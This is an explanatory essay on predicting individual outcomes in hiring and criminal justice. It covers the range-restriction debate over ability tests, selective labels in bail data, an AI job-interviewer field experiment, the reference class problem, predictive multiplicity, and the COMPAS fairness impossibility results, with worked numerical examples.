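Sackett and colleagues object that the studies reporting U were unusual because they were generally predictive, with applicants taking a test and researchers later measuring the performance of those hired. But about 80% of the studies in these reviews were concurrent, meaning existing employees took the test. Their employer had almost never used that test to hire them, so their scores could be nearly as varied as applicants' scores. Even if an employer hired the top tenth of applicants on some other basis that correlated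 .50 with the test, the spread of test scores would shrink by only 11%. If the spread had not shrunk at all, applying a U of 1.66 would inflate a true correlation of .30 to .46.

Sackett's group therefore adjusts only when it has a sound estimate of the restriction. SIOP, the professional society for workplace psychologists, reports the principle as "when in doubt, don't correct."

Oh, Le and Roth (2023) reply in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation* that range restriction can be substantial in concurrent studies too. Sackett's group accepts that this can happen, for instance when an employer hires at most one applicant in ten on a basis that correlates above .70 with the test. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023) respond in *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis*, where they argue that such settings are uncommon and that reviews should not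 assume them.

Kulikowski (2023) argues in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability* that the group overlooks how employers select for ability without testing it. Employers ask for qualifications and hold interviews, both of which favour people with higher ability. Workers also move towards jobs that suit their abilities, so people in the same job end up with similar ability. He adds that the 1998 figure of .51 was for jobs of medium complexity, while the revised figure covers jobs of all kinds.

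Other critics say that Sackett's group assumed the size of the restriction even though data were available. Most of the older ability studies came from the U.S. Employment Service, which recorded how widely scores varied in each group of employees, and they varied less than in the workforce as a whole. People who apply for the same job are already somewhat alike, so the workforce is not quite the right comparison, but Sackett and Ostgaard estimated in 1994 that this makes a difference of only about 10%.

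This last objection is strong for ability tests. If employees' scores had 70% of the spread of applicants' scores, a correlation of .31 among employees would imply about .42 among applicants, the same as the unadjusted figure for structured interviews. How the dispute is resolved matters a lot to an employer deciding whether to use an ability test. On the old figures, dropping the test from a combination of six methods lowered the combination's validity from .66 to .46, but on the revised figures it lowers it only from .61 to .56. The dispute matters less to someone deciding how far to trust one applicant's score. Across the whole disputed range of correlations, from .23 to .51, the share of top-half scorers who perform above the median rises only from 57% to 67%.

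### Outcomes that nobody sees

The usual correction also assumes that scores and outcomes have the same straight-line relationship among rejected applicants as among the people hired. Nobody can check this, because the rejected applicants never did the job. In *The Selective Labels Problem*, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) study a harder version of this problem, in which the earlier decision-makers knew things that are missing from the data.

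Suppose 200 defendants have identical files. A judge releases the 100 who arrive with a relative and a believable plan, and jails the other 100. Twenty of the released defendants fail to return to court. A model trained on these records will assign a 20% risk to everyone with this file, including the jailed defendants. If the jailed defendants' real risk was 50%, a court that relied on that score to release them would make a serious mistake. Testing the model on the recorded outcomes would not reveal the problem, because every recorded outcome comes from someone the judge released.

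Hiring has the same problem. If recruiters reject applicants who are rude on the phone without recording it, a model trained on the people they hired may find that a certain kind of résumé predicts success, when it does so only among people who were polite on the phone.

A common remedy is to give extra weight to released defendants who resemble the jailed ones. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* explains why this often fails even when the data include everything the judge knew. If judges jail everyone with a certain kind of record, there are no released defendants with that kind of record to weight. The paper proposes a remedy that uses cases on which experts agree. A developer could fill in the missing outcomes by assuming that unanimous decisions were right, but this would be circular if the purpose was to find out whether the judges were right.

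An employer could hire a few low scorers at random and see how they do. Courts can't easily release defendants at random, but many assign cases to judges almost at random, and some judges are more lenient than others.

### Comparing lenient judges with strict ones

Lakkaraju and colleagues use these differences between judges in a method they call contraction. With made-up numbers, it works as follows:

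1. The court assigns 100 defendants to a lenient judge, who releases 90, and a comparable 100 to a strict judge, who releases 70.
2. Of the strict judge's 70, 12 fail to return to court.
3. An algorithm, trained on other cases, ranks the lenient judge's 90 released defendants by risk.
4. The researcher removes the 20 with the highest predicted risk, as if the algorithm had jailed them. This leaves 70, the same number that the strict judge released.
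5. The lenient judge really did release these 70, so the researcher can look up how many failed to return. If 10 did, the algorithm chose better than the strict judge.

With contraction, the researcher never has to guess how a jailed defendant would have behaved. The comparison is fair only if the two groups of defendants were alike to begin with, which random assignment makes likely when the groups are large. The algorithm also benefits from the lenient judge's decision to jail ten people. If that judge was unusually good at spotting danger in the courtroom, some of the algorithm's apparent success is due to the judge. Contraction can only test an algorithm that jails more people than the lenient judge did, because there are no outcomes for the people that judge jailed.

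*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) applied the idea to New York City bail decisions from 2008 to 2013. Judges there were supposed to consider only whether a defendant would fail to appear in court. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) point out in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* that such predictions are extremely hard, even for experienced judges. Kleinberg and colleagues found that judges released nearly half of the 1% of defendants whom the algorithm rated riskiest, and more than half of those released then failed to appear.

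In a simulation, following the algorithm could either cut failures to appear by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing failures to appear. Contraction alone could not produce these figures, because both policies would release some people whom judges had jailed. Kleinberg and colleagues had to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar recorded characteristics. They then checked how the results would change if the jailed defendants were riskier than their records suggested.

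They also tested whether what judges see in the courtroom improves their decisions. They trained a second model to predict, from the recorded facts alone, whom a judge would release. Releasing defendants according to these predictions worked better than the judges' own decisions. Whatever else the judges responded to, such as a defendant's manner or their own mood that day, seems to have made their decisions worse on balance. Meehl had expected the same of experts who look for "broken legs", the unusual facts that would justify overriding a formula.

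A judge might still say that releasing a high-risk defendant who has small children at home, or jailing a low-risk defendant accused of a violent crime, was a deliberate choice and not a mistake. Kleinberg and colleagues found improvements for several kinds of crime, including violent crime, but they could not check every aim a judge might have. In a separate study of New York judges, Ashesh Rambachan tested whether any consistent set of aims, combined with information missing from the data, could explain each judge's decisions. He found that some judges' decisions could not be explained this way, and he estimates that at least 20% of judges make systematic prediction mistakes, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. This result is more cautious than the simulation's and harder to dismiss as a difference in values.

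The simulated gains also depend on courts following the algorithm's recommendations, and judges often overrule such tools. When judges follow a recommendation, they may have reasons other than its accuracy. Albright (2024) compared bail cases with and without algorithmic recommendations. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 50% in borderline cases. Albright thinks judges were more willing to release people because they could point to the recommendation if someone they released later committed a violent crime. A simulation that replaces the judge with the algorithm leaves out such reactions.

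### AI systems as job interviewers

Companies have more freedom to experiment than courts. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment company hiring customer service staff in the Philippines. The company received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025 and randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible applicants to three groups. One group spoke to a human recruiter, another spoke to an AI voice agent that introduced itself as an AI, and the third could choose. Both kinds of interviewer used the same list of questions. Applicants then took a language and reasoning test, and a human recruiter decided whether to offer each one a job.

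The company's recruiters did not expect much of the AI. About half of those surveyed predicted that fewer of its interviewees would stay in the job, and only 13% predicted that more would. The results for the two groups without a choice were as follows:

| | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 13,557 | 40,103 |
| Received a job offer | 1,179 (8.70%) | 3,904 (9.73%) |
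| Started the job | 763 (5.63%) | 2,653 (6.62%) |
| Still employed a month later | 626 (4.62%) | 2,172 (5.42%) |
| Stayed a month, as a share of those who started | 82% | 82% |

Applicants interviewed by the AI were therefore 12% more likely to get an offer, 18% more likely to start and 17% more likely to be in the job a month later. The last row shows that people who started work after an AI interview were no more likely to stay than other starters, so the 17% gain came from more applicants getting offers and starting. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports 6% better retention among people who accepted an offer and started the job, but the study found this difference among everyone who accepted an offer, whether or not they started.

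Equal retention is still evidence in the AI's favour. If its interviews had only made recruiters more generous, the additional hires should have been weaker, and more of them should have left. Jabarian and Henkel think the AI collected better information. Half of its interviews covered ten or more of the 14 possible topics, compared with a quarter of the human ones. The AI's interviews also had more back-and-forth, and in the human interviews, applicants who had more back-and-forth with the interviewer were more likely to get offers.

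The experiment does not fully separate the effect of using an AI interviewer from the effect of having someone other than the interviewer make the decision. In the human group, the recruiter who conducted the interview also made the decision. In the AI group, the recruiter reviewed a conversation they had not taken part in, and knew that an AI had conducted it. Recruiters gave these interviews higher scores, mostly by awarding fewer low ones, and put less weight on interview scores when deciding. A company might get some of the benefit by having one human interview applicants and another decide. A third group with this arrangement would have tested that.

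One month is also a short time, and staying in a job is different from doing it well. In a 2026 version of their study, Jabarian and Henkel report that the people hired after AI interviews were no less productive. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI recruitment, cautions that the experiment covers one provider, one labour market and one family of jobs. About 5% of the AI interviews ended because applicants would not talk to an AI, and another 7% had technical faults. After the experiment, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory position at the recruitment company.

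This experiment compares two ways of gathering information for a human decision, so it doesn't test whether an AI's own verdict on an applicant is correct. It also can't show whether recruiters rejected the right people, because more than 90% of applicants in both groups got no offer, and nobody knows how they would have performed.

Applicants also select themselves. In the group that could choose, 78% took the AI interviewer, and applicants with lower test scores were more likely to do so. The choice is therefore a clue about the applicant. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a follow-up by Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi that models what happens when employers use this clue. In the simulations, employers make better hires, but weaker applicants end up worse off than if the company had assigned interviewers at random. The company did not actually hire under each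 rule.

Some applicants never finish the interview. *Better Together* (2025) reports an experiment in which all 4,323 applicants for four real jobs were invited to an AI interview lasting 30 to 40 minutes. Only 1,108 completed it. A company that compared those who finished with everyone else might conclude that the interview identified good workers, when it had mainly identified those who wanted the job most. The experiment avoided this by keeping the applicants the same and varying whether recruiters saw a report of the interview.

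### How predictable lives are

Complete records would not make people fully predictable. The best-known test of this is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020. It used data from a long-running American study of families whose children were born in large cities around 2000. Research teams received thousands of facts about more than 4,000 families, collected from the child's birth to age nine, and used them to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, eviction and whether a parent had lost a job. The organisers scored the predictions against outcomes they had withheld for some of the families.

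Many of the 160 teams used the machine learning methods of the time. The best predictions accounted for about 20% of the variation in grades and in material hardship, and about 5% in the other four outcomes. They were only slightly better than those of a simple statistical model that used four variables picked by a sociologist.

Explaining 20% of the variation corresponds to a correlation of about .45, slightly above the average for structured interviews, and explaining 5% corresponds to about .22, close to the newest estimate for ability tests. Many people nonetheless took these results as a failure of prediction. Such predictions are useful to an employer who hires thousands of people, because small gains add up, but much less useful to someone who needs to know how one child will turn out.

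The Challenge's evidence about methods is now old. Savcisens and colleagues (2023) have since trained a model on detailed Danish records of people's health, work and income, treating each life as a sequence of events, much as a language model treats text. It predicted who would die within four years more accurately than earlier methods, which suggests that larger and richer records can help with at least some outcomes. But early death is closely related to age and recorded illness, and the result doesn't show that grades or job loss are equally predictable.

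Lundberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families from the American study at length to find out why predictions had gone wrong. They distinguish two kinds of error. One arises because a model has too few cases to learn the right pattern, and data from more families would reduce it. The other would remain no matter how many families took part, because the surveys missed or poorly measured something important, or because the event that changed a child's life happened after the child was nine.

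## Whether one person has a true risk

A court cannot check a 30% risk of rearrest against one defendant's outcome, because the figure is compatible with what happens whether or not she is arrested again. A calibration test checks the figure only across everyone who receives it. But the judge is deciding about one defendant, who belongs to many groups whose rearrest rates may differ.

### One person in two groups

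Suppose Maria is 45 and has four previous convictions. In the court's records, police rearrested 200 of the 1,000 people over 40 and 400 of the 1,000 people with at least three convictions. A model that uses only age gives Maria a risk of 20%, and one that uses only convictions gives her 40%. Both models are calibrated, and more data of the same kind would only confirm both figures. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Maria's risk depends on the group, or reference class, she is compared with, and the data do not determine which group to use.

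Suppose Maria belongs to two groups whose arrest rates are known. Those rates do not determine the rate among people who belong to both groups. If there are 100 such people, police could have arrested none or all of them without changing either group's total. If records show that police arrested 35 of the 100, Maria's risk seems to be 35%. But she also has no job, a bad knee and a sister who lives nearby. Each added fact shrinks the group, until Maria is its only member and there are no past cases left to count. Whoever estimates her risk has to stop adding facts before then, and stopping at different points gives different estimates.

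### What the figure could mean

The statistician Philip Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, sorts theories of probability by whether they apply to groups or to individuals. A frequency theory defines a probability as a rate in a group. The actress Angelina Jolie wrote in 2013 that her doctors had estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87%. Dawid thinks the figure came from a genetics company's website, which gave risks of "up to 87%" for people with a fault in one of two genes. That figure describes carriers as a group, and Dawid asks whether Jolie was right to treat it as a fact about herself.

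Other theories do apply to individuals. One treats probability as a propensity, a real tendency in a thing or situation, as arsenic has a tendency to kill whether or not anyone swallows it. People probably mean something like this by someone's true risk. But the theory offers little guidance on how to measure a propensity, except by going back to frequencies. The probability also may not approach a stable value as an investigator learns more. With complete knowledge of a coin toss, for example, the probability of heads might be 0 or 1.

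Dawid leans towards a personal theory, in which a probability expresses the odds at which someone would bet, given what they know. Two forecasters with different information can then give Maria different risks without either making a mistake. A group's rate gives someone the right odds only while they know nothing that distinguishes Maria from the rest of the group.

Outcomes can still discredit a forecaster, though this view of risk may sound too subjective for a court. If it rains every other day, a forecaster who always says 50% is calibrated overall, but she fails a test that checks only every second day, because it rains on all of those days or none of them. The strictest version of this test covers every set of days that a checker could pick out using the forecaster's own information. Dawid proved in 1982 that if two forecasters use the same information and both pass this test over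 an endless sequence, their forecasts must eventually become almost identical.

This result doesn't establish a true risk for Maria. Either forecaster could change any finite number of forecasts, including hers, and still pass. No method can guarantee forecasts that pass, and forecasters with more information would converge on different figures. Dawid concludes that nobody should judge forecasts by their closeness to objective individual risks, because "there are no such things". In his view, 30% is a reasonable figure for Maria if it is based on appropriate information and comes from a forecaster whose other figures have held up. He suggests that a statute could specify which facts a parole assessment should use. Legislators would then choose the reference class.

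### Equally accurate models, opposite verdicts

Modern models use dozens of facts, so the choice of reference class is harder to see, but it still affects people. Developers can often train several models that are about equally accurate and yet disagree about particular people, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, illustrate it with 100 cases and four models. Here is their example with the cases turned into released prisoners, 25 in each row:

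| | New arrests | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, moved away | 0 | no | no | no | yes |
| Younger, returned home | 25 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Older, moved away | 25 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Older, returned home | 0 | yes | no | no | no |

Each model adds or subtracts points for being older and for returning home, and predicts an arrest if the total passes a threshold. No rule of this kind gets more than 75 people right, and all four models get exactly 75. Any two of them give different predictions for 50 people. For every prisoner, at least one model would predict an arrest and at least one other would not.

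Real data are less extreme. Marx and colleagues studied a well-known set of COMPAS records and found that a model only 1% less accurate than the best one could give a different prediction for over 17% of people. For 44% of people, at least one model within that 1% margin would reverse the best model's prediction. The models can disagree this much because they make many mistakes. When two yes-or-no models disagree about someone, one of them must be wrong, so more accurate models can disagree about fewer people.

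Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, found less disagreement when they studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. They trained 78 similarly accurate models to predict whether a released prisoner would return to prison for a new crime within five years, and tested them on 1,881 releases from 2019. All 78 agreed in nearly 70% of cases, and two models picked at random agreed 91% of the time. Most disagreements were about people close to the threshold.

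This may be partly because Singh and Castillo accepted only models that met further conditions, such as never raising a prisoner's score for progress in rehabilitation. They also counted disagreements only among the models their search happened to produce, whereas Marx and colleagues looked for the competing model most likely to reverse each prediction. A 79th model might therefore give a different verdict on some of the people about whom all 78 agreed.

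Different scores do not always lead to different decisions. For *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), Lee, Alvero and colleagues trained two models on slightly different admissions records from a selective American university. The models placed 73.2% of 19,545 applicants in different tenths of the ranking. Admissions officers saw one model's score for each applicant, chosen at random. Where the models disagreed, applicants were admitted 0.42 percentage points more often when officers saw the higher score, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the margin of error extends to about one percentage point, and only about 4% of these applicants got in, so the experiment can't rule out an effect that would matter to them. The officers also read the rest of each application, which a program that rejects people automatically would not do.

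### Whether such a verdict is arbitrary

If two models are equally good but only one would lead to Maria's release, it is hard to justify following the other. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) argues that in medicine, picking one such model is "effectively arbitrary" and exposes some patients to harm they would have avoided under another.

The philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, whom the paper cites, do not think an isolated arbitrary decision wrongs anyone, unless the person has some other right to a reasoned decision. A bank that uses a poor method to choose borrowers fails to serve its own interests, but it has no duty to applicants to serve those interests well. Creel and Hellman worry more about scale. An applicant whom one recruiter rejects for a silly reason can try another recruiter, but if every employer buys the same model, they will all reject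 her for the same reason.

Their argument is more convincing for lenders and employers than for courts, since a defendant has a much stronger claim to a reasoned decision. Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of the competing models produces, extending the principle that doubt should favour the accused. Among prisoners released in 2019, this policy wrongly flagged 28% of those who did not reoffend, compared with 43% for models trained only to be accurate, but it missed 31% of those who did, compared with 17%. A higher threshold would also have reduced wrongful flags and increased misses, so a court would still have to weigh one kind of error against the other.

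A court could also ask for the score to be withheld in such cases. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes a method that combines models trained on different samples of the data and withholds any prediction that would be arbitrary.

### Defining correctness without a true individual risk

Some computer scientists have tried to define correct predictions without assuming that individuals have true risks. In 2018, Ursula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced one such definition, multicalibration, which requires a model to be calibrated within every group on a list of possibly overlapping groups. If the list includes people over 40 and people with at least three convictions, both of the simple models that scored Maria fail. The age model gives 20% to the 100 people in both groups, and the convictions model gives them 40%, but police arrested 35 of them.

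A model that gives all 100 a score of 35% could pass, but so could models that divide them further:

- One model divides them by employment. It gives 10% to the 50 people with jobs, of whom police arrested 5, and 60% to the 50 without, of whom police arrested 30.
- Another divides them by address. It gives 20% to the 50 people in quiet areas, of whom police arrested 10, and 50% to the 50 in busy areas, of whom police arrested 25.

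If Maria is unemployed and lives in a quiet area, one model gives her a 60% risk and the other gives her 20%, and both are calibrated for every group on the list. The developer could add more groups, but each needs enough people to give a reliable rate. Multicalibration therefore protects Maria from a score that is systematically wrong for a group on the list, but it doesn't determine one correct score for her. Somebody also has to choose the list, and calibration within groups can conflict with other ideas of equal treatment.

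*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) adapts an idea from cryptography. A test receives a person's file and an outcome, which is either what really happened or the result of tossing a coin weighted by the model's probability for that person. The test labels the outcome "real" or "simulated". A model passes if every test on an agreed list labels simulated outcomes "real" about as often as it does real ones.

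A test could label an outcome "real" whenever the file belongs to someone over 40 and the outcome is an arrest. If the model underestimates arrests among people over 40, this test will label real outcomes "real" more often than simulated ones. To pass, the model must get that group's average right. Tests can therefore serve the same purpose as groups, and Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, notes that the definition is formally equivalent to multicalibration. Dwork and colleagues also define stricter versions in which the tests have more access to the model, and show that these can require much more complex models.

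A model that passes all the listed tests may still not give the true probabilities. For example, weather records could not distinguish a world in which every day has a 50% chance of rain from one in which God chose the rainy days at random before time began. Yet in the second world, each day's chance of rain was always 0 or 1. Perdomo adds that when predictions influence outcomes, a model can pass every test and still explain none of the variation in what happens.

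### Reconciling two models

The rain example comes from Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, who accept that data can't reveal individual probabilities. They argue that two people who agree on the data nevertheless can't go on disagreeing about most individuals, because the disagreement itself shows where a model is wrong. Their procedure works as follows:

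1. Find everyone for whom the two models' predictions differ by more than a chosen margin. Separate the people to whom the first model gives the higher risk from those to whom the second does.
2. Use fresh data to find how often the outcome really occurred in each of these groups. The models' average predictions for a group differ by more than the margin, so at least one of them must be wrong by more than half of it.
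3. Pick the model and group with the largest error, giving more weight to larger groups, and shift that model's predictions for the group by the size of the error.
4. Repeat until the models agree within the margin about almost everyone.

Each correction makes a model more accurate. Its average squared error, meaning the average of (prediction − outcome)², falls by

share of all people who are in the group × (average error for the group)²

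Squared error cannot fall below zero, so the corrections must come to an end.

Models A and B from the table disagree about all 50 older prisoners. If "yes" counts as 100% and "no" as 0%, A gives each of them 100% and B gives each of them 0%. Police arrested 25 of the 50, so each model is 50 points away from the group's actual arrest rate. The procedure corrects each model once, after which both give every older prisoner 50%, and their squared errors fall from 0.25 to 0.125. The models now agree about everybody, but they are still badly wrong about the older prisoners, since police arrested all of those who moved away and none of those who returned home. Reconciling the corrected models with Model C would fix the prediction for those who moved away but leave those who returned home at 50%.

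Roth and colleagues therefore promise that the models' predictions will agree, but not that they will be true. The amount of data needed doesn't depend on how complicated the models are, but halving the share of people on whom they may still disagree takes roughly eight times as much data.

They attribute predictive multiplicity to developers searching only among models of one type, such as the points rules in the table. Their corrections can produce a model of a different type. A court that wants a short points scale, which a defendant could check by hand, may therefore have to accept more disagreement between models.

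Roth and colleagues also consider Kasey, who is among the 1% of people on whom two reconciled models still disagree. The models' agreement about nearly everyone else is little comfort to him. Because few people are in his position, they suggest that an institution could refer them to a panel of experts or use the more favourable prediction. None of this helps people who disagree about the criterion, such as those who think arrest is a poor record of offending.

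### The objection to statistical evidence

Some philosophers object even to an accurate figure on which every model agrees, because it describes people like Maria and not Maria herself. L. Jonathan Cohen gave an example in 1977. A rodeo has 1,000 spectators, but only 499 paid. The organisers sue one spectator for not paying, with no other evidence against him. The chance that he did not pay is 50.1%, and civil courts require only that a claim be more likely true than not. Most people still think the spectator should win. They would feel differently if a witness reported seeing him climb the fence, even though witnesses make mistakes. One explanation is that the witness would probably not have reported this if he had paid, whereas the attendance figures would have been the same.

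Holm (2023), in *Statistical evidence and algorithmic decision-making*, applies this concern to algorithms. A bank may want to lend to everyone who will repay. It can't observe who will, so it predicts this from facts such as employment and credit history. An applicant who would repay in full gets the same score as a future defaulter with the same file. Holm argues that the bank should not rely exclusively on a purely statistical prediction. He rejects the objection that any evidence should count if it leads to more correct decisions.

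The usual reply is that all evidence about people relies on generalising from other cases. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer has defended a version of it. A court believes the witness at the rodeo because people with good eyesight and a clear view are usually right about what they see. A bank values an applicant's repayment record because people who have repaid in the past usually repay again. On this view, the attendance figures are weak evidence, but of the same kind as the witness's testimony and the repayment record.

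One difference the reply leaves out is that the climb over the fence caused the witness's report. *Bare statistical evidence and the legitimacy of software-based judicial decisions* (2023) argues that some probabilities calculated by software are more than bare statistics, but raises problems for predictions of reoffending that are only bare statistics. A program that compares a suspect's fingerprints with those at the scene, for instance, works from a trace that the culprit left. But a loan default or new offence that has not happened yet cannot have left a trace. If banks and courts required such a trace for predictions about the future, they would have to ignore the predictions of loan officers and judges as well as those of algorithms.

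The objection is therefore most persuasive when a decision implies that someone has already done something wrong, and least persuasive when a bank is only setting the price of a loan. Bail falls in between, because a defendant may lose her liberty over something she has not done. A judge who detains her for threatening a witness is also generalising from what other people who made threats went on to do. But she could have avoided that detention by not making the threat, whereas she cannot change her age at first arrest if that is what raises her score.

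## Why fairness criteria for groups conflict

Even if a court could settle which score is right for Maria, it would still have to consider how the scores treat groups. If a tool makes mistakes about one racial group much more often than about another, many people will call it unfair. But there are different ways to count mistakes, and a 2016 argument about COMPAS showed that the same scores can look fair on one count and unfair on another. Researchers soon proved that no score could have satisfied both sides.

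### The argument over COMPAS

The news organisation ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and checked who was arrested again within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 as low risk, and ProPublica counted every score above 4 as "higher risk".

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
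|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |

The two sides drew on three different rates from this table:

- The false positive rate is the share of people without a new arrest whom the tool had labelled higher risk. It was 45% for Black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23% for white defendants (349 of 1,488).
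- The false negative rate is the share of people with a new arrest whom the tool had labelled low risk. It was 28% for Black defendants (532 of 1,901) and 48% for white defendants (461 of 966).
- The positive predictive value is the share of people labelled higher risk who did have a new arrest. It was 63% for Black defendants (1,369 of 2,174) and 59% for white defendants (505 of 854).

ProPublica relied on the first two rates and concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, relied on the third and concluded that the tool was fair, because a "higher risk" label meant roughly the same chance of a new arrest whatever the defendant's race. The scores were also close to calibrated by race. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) reports that 60% of white defendants and 61% of Black defendants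 with a score of seven had a new arrest.

ProPublica replied that Northpointe was looking at the tool from the point of view of its customers, mainly judges, and that the tool looks very different to a defendant it wrongly classifies. A judge who sees the label wants to know how likely an arrest is, which the predictive value measures. The false positive rate matters to a defendant who will stay out of trouble, because she wants to know how likely the tool is to label her a danger anyway.

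*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) found that a large gap in error rates remained when only scores above seven counted as high risk, a higher cut-off than ProPublica's, which some critics thought was too low. Differences in criminal history did not fully explain the gap. Among people without a new arrest, the odds of a higher-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, and still 1.7 times as high after adjusting for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge.

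*ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica mistakenly kept too many people with new arrests in its data, which raised the overall arrest rate from 36% to 45%. The error makes the predictive values in the table too high, but it hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates on which ProPublica based its charge.

### The arithmetic behind the gap

Chouldechova showed that the three rates are tied together by the base rate, so nobody can set all of them freely. The link takes three steps to derive. In a group of N people with base rate p:

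1. The number of people with a new arrest is pN. The tool correctly flags (1 − FNR) × pN of them, where FNR is the false negative rate.
2. These correct flags are a share PPV of all flags, where PPV is the positive predictive value. The number of wrong flags is therefore the number of correct flags × (1 − PPV)/PPV.
3. Dividing the wrong flags by the (1 − p)N people without a new arrest gives the false positive rate, FPR:

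FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Suppose a tool has a PPV of 70% and an FNR of 30% in two groups of 1,000 people:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a new arrest | 500 (50%) | 200 (20%) |
| Of these, people the tool flags | 350 | 140 |
| Everyone the tool flags | 500 | 200 |
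| Wrong flags | 150 | 60 |
| People without a new arrest | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 150 ÷ 500 = 30% | 60 ÷ 800 = 7.5% |

Among people who stay out of trouble, the tool flags those in Group A four times as often as those in Group B. This would be true even if the tool had no information about group membership.

Chouldechova describes three ways to trade the rates against one another. The first equalises the false positive rates and lets the false negative rates differ. To lower Group A's false positive rate to 7.5% with the same PPV, the tool could flag only 125 people in the group, and it would miss about 412 of the 500 who had a new arrest, up from 150. The second equalises the false negative rates and lets the false positive rates differ, as in the table. The third lets the PPV differ. If both groups had false positive and false negative rates of 30%, a flagged person would have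 a 70% chance of a new arrest in Group A and a 37% chance in Group B.

In the Broward County data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If COMPAS had had a positive predictive value of 60% and a false negative rate of 38% for both groups, its false positive rates under the formula would have been 44% and 27%. Most of the gap that ProPublica reported would therefore have remained even if the other two measures had been equal for both groups.

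### The theorem for risk scores

Chouldechova's formula concerns yes-or-no labels, but many tools produce a probability. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, consider three conditions that such scores might meet:

- Calibration within groups: the scores are calibrated in each group separately.
- Balance for the negative class: people for whom the outcome does not occur have the same average score in both groups.
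- Balance for the positive class: people for whom it does occur have the same average score in both groups.

Three fairness criteria for risk scores usually conflict. The first is calibration within each group: of the people given a score of 70%, 70% should have the predicted outcome. The second is that people who have the outcome should get the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people who don't have it should too. "Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores" proves that a set of scores can meet all three only if the predictions are perfect or the two groups have the same base rate, meaning the same share of people with the outcome.

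The proof is short. If the scores are calibrated, the average score in a group must equal its base rate p. Call the average score x among people without a new arrest and y among people with one. Then

(1 − p)x + py = p, so (1 − p)x = p(1 − y)

In Group A, where p is 50%, x must equal 1 − y. If people with a new arrest have an average score (y) of 60%, the others must have an average (x) of 40%. In Group B, where p is 20%, x must equal a quarter of 1 − y, so if people with a new arrest average 60%, the others must average 10%. The balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. But x can equal both 1 − y and a quarter of 1 − y only if x and 1 − y are both zero, so everyone with a new arrest must have had a score of 100% and everyone else 0%.

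If the base rates are equal, the two equations are the same and the conflict disappears. A tool could then meet all three conditions by giving everyone the base rate as a score, though that score would be uninformative. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan also show that scores can come close to meeting all three conditions only if predictions are close to perfect or base rates are close to equal.

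A developer can keep calibration and one of the balance conditions, but sometimes only by making the scores worse. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) shows how. Suppose people with a new arrest have an average score of 60% in Group A and 70% in Group B, and nobody can improve the scores for Group A. The developer could pick a fifth of Group B at random, ignore their files and give each of them Group B's base rate of 20%. The average for people with a new arrest in Group B then falls to 60%, because 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%. The scores stay calibrated, but nobody in Group A is better off, and in Group B some high-risk people now get low scores and some low-risk people get higher scores than before. Pleiss and colleagues prove that no method does better under their assumptions, and they find the result unsettling because chance decides whose information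 is used.

### Calibrated scores with equal error rates

The impossibility results apply when a single output has to meet all the conditions. A court has two outputs, the score and the decision based on it. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Reich and Vijaykumar, 2021) proves that calibrated scores can sometimes lead to decisions with equal error rates, even when base rates differ and everyone faces the same threshold. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (Petersen, Ganz and colleagues, 2023) says that people who think this is impossible have misread the theorems.

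Suppose a court wants Group B to have the same error rates as Group A, 30% for each kind of error. The developer could use four scores:

| | People | New arrests | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, flagged | 500 | 350 | 70% |
| Group A, not flagged | 500 | 150 | 30% |
| Group B, flagged | 380 | 140 | 37% |
| Group B, not flagged | 620 | 60 | 10% |

Every score is calibrated. If the court flags everyone with a score above 35%, then in each group it will wrongly flag 30% of the people who have no new arrest and miss 30% of the people who do.

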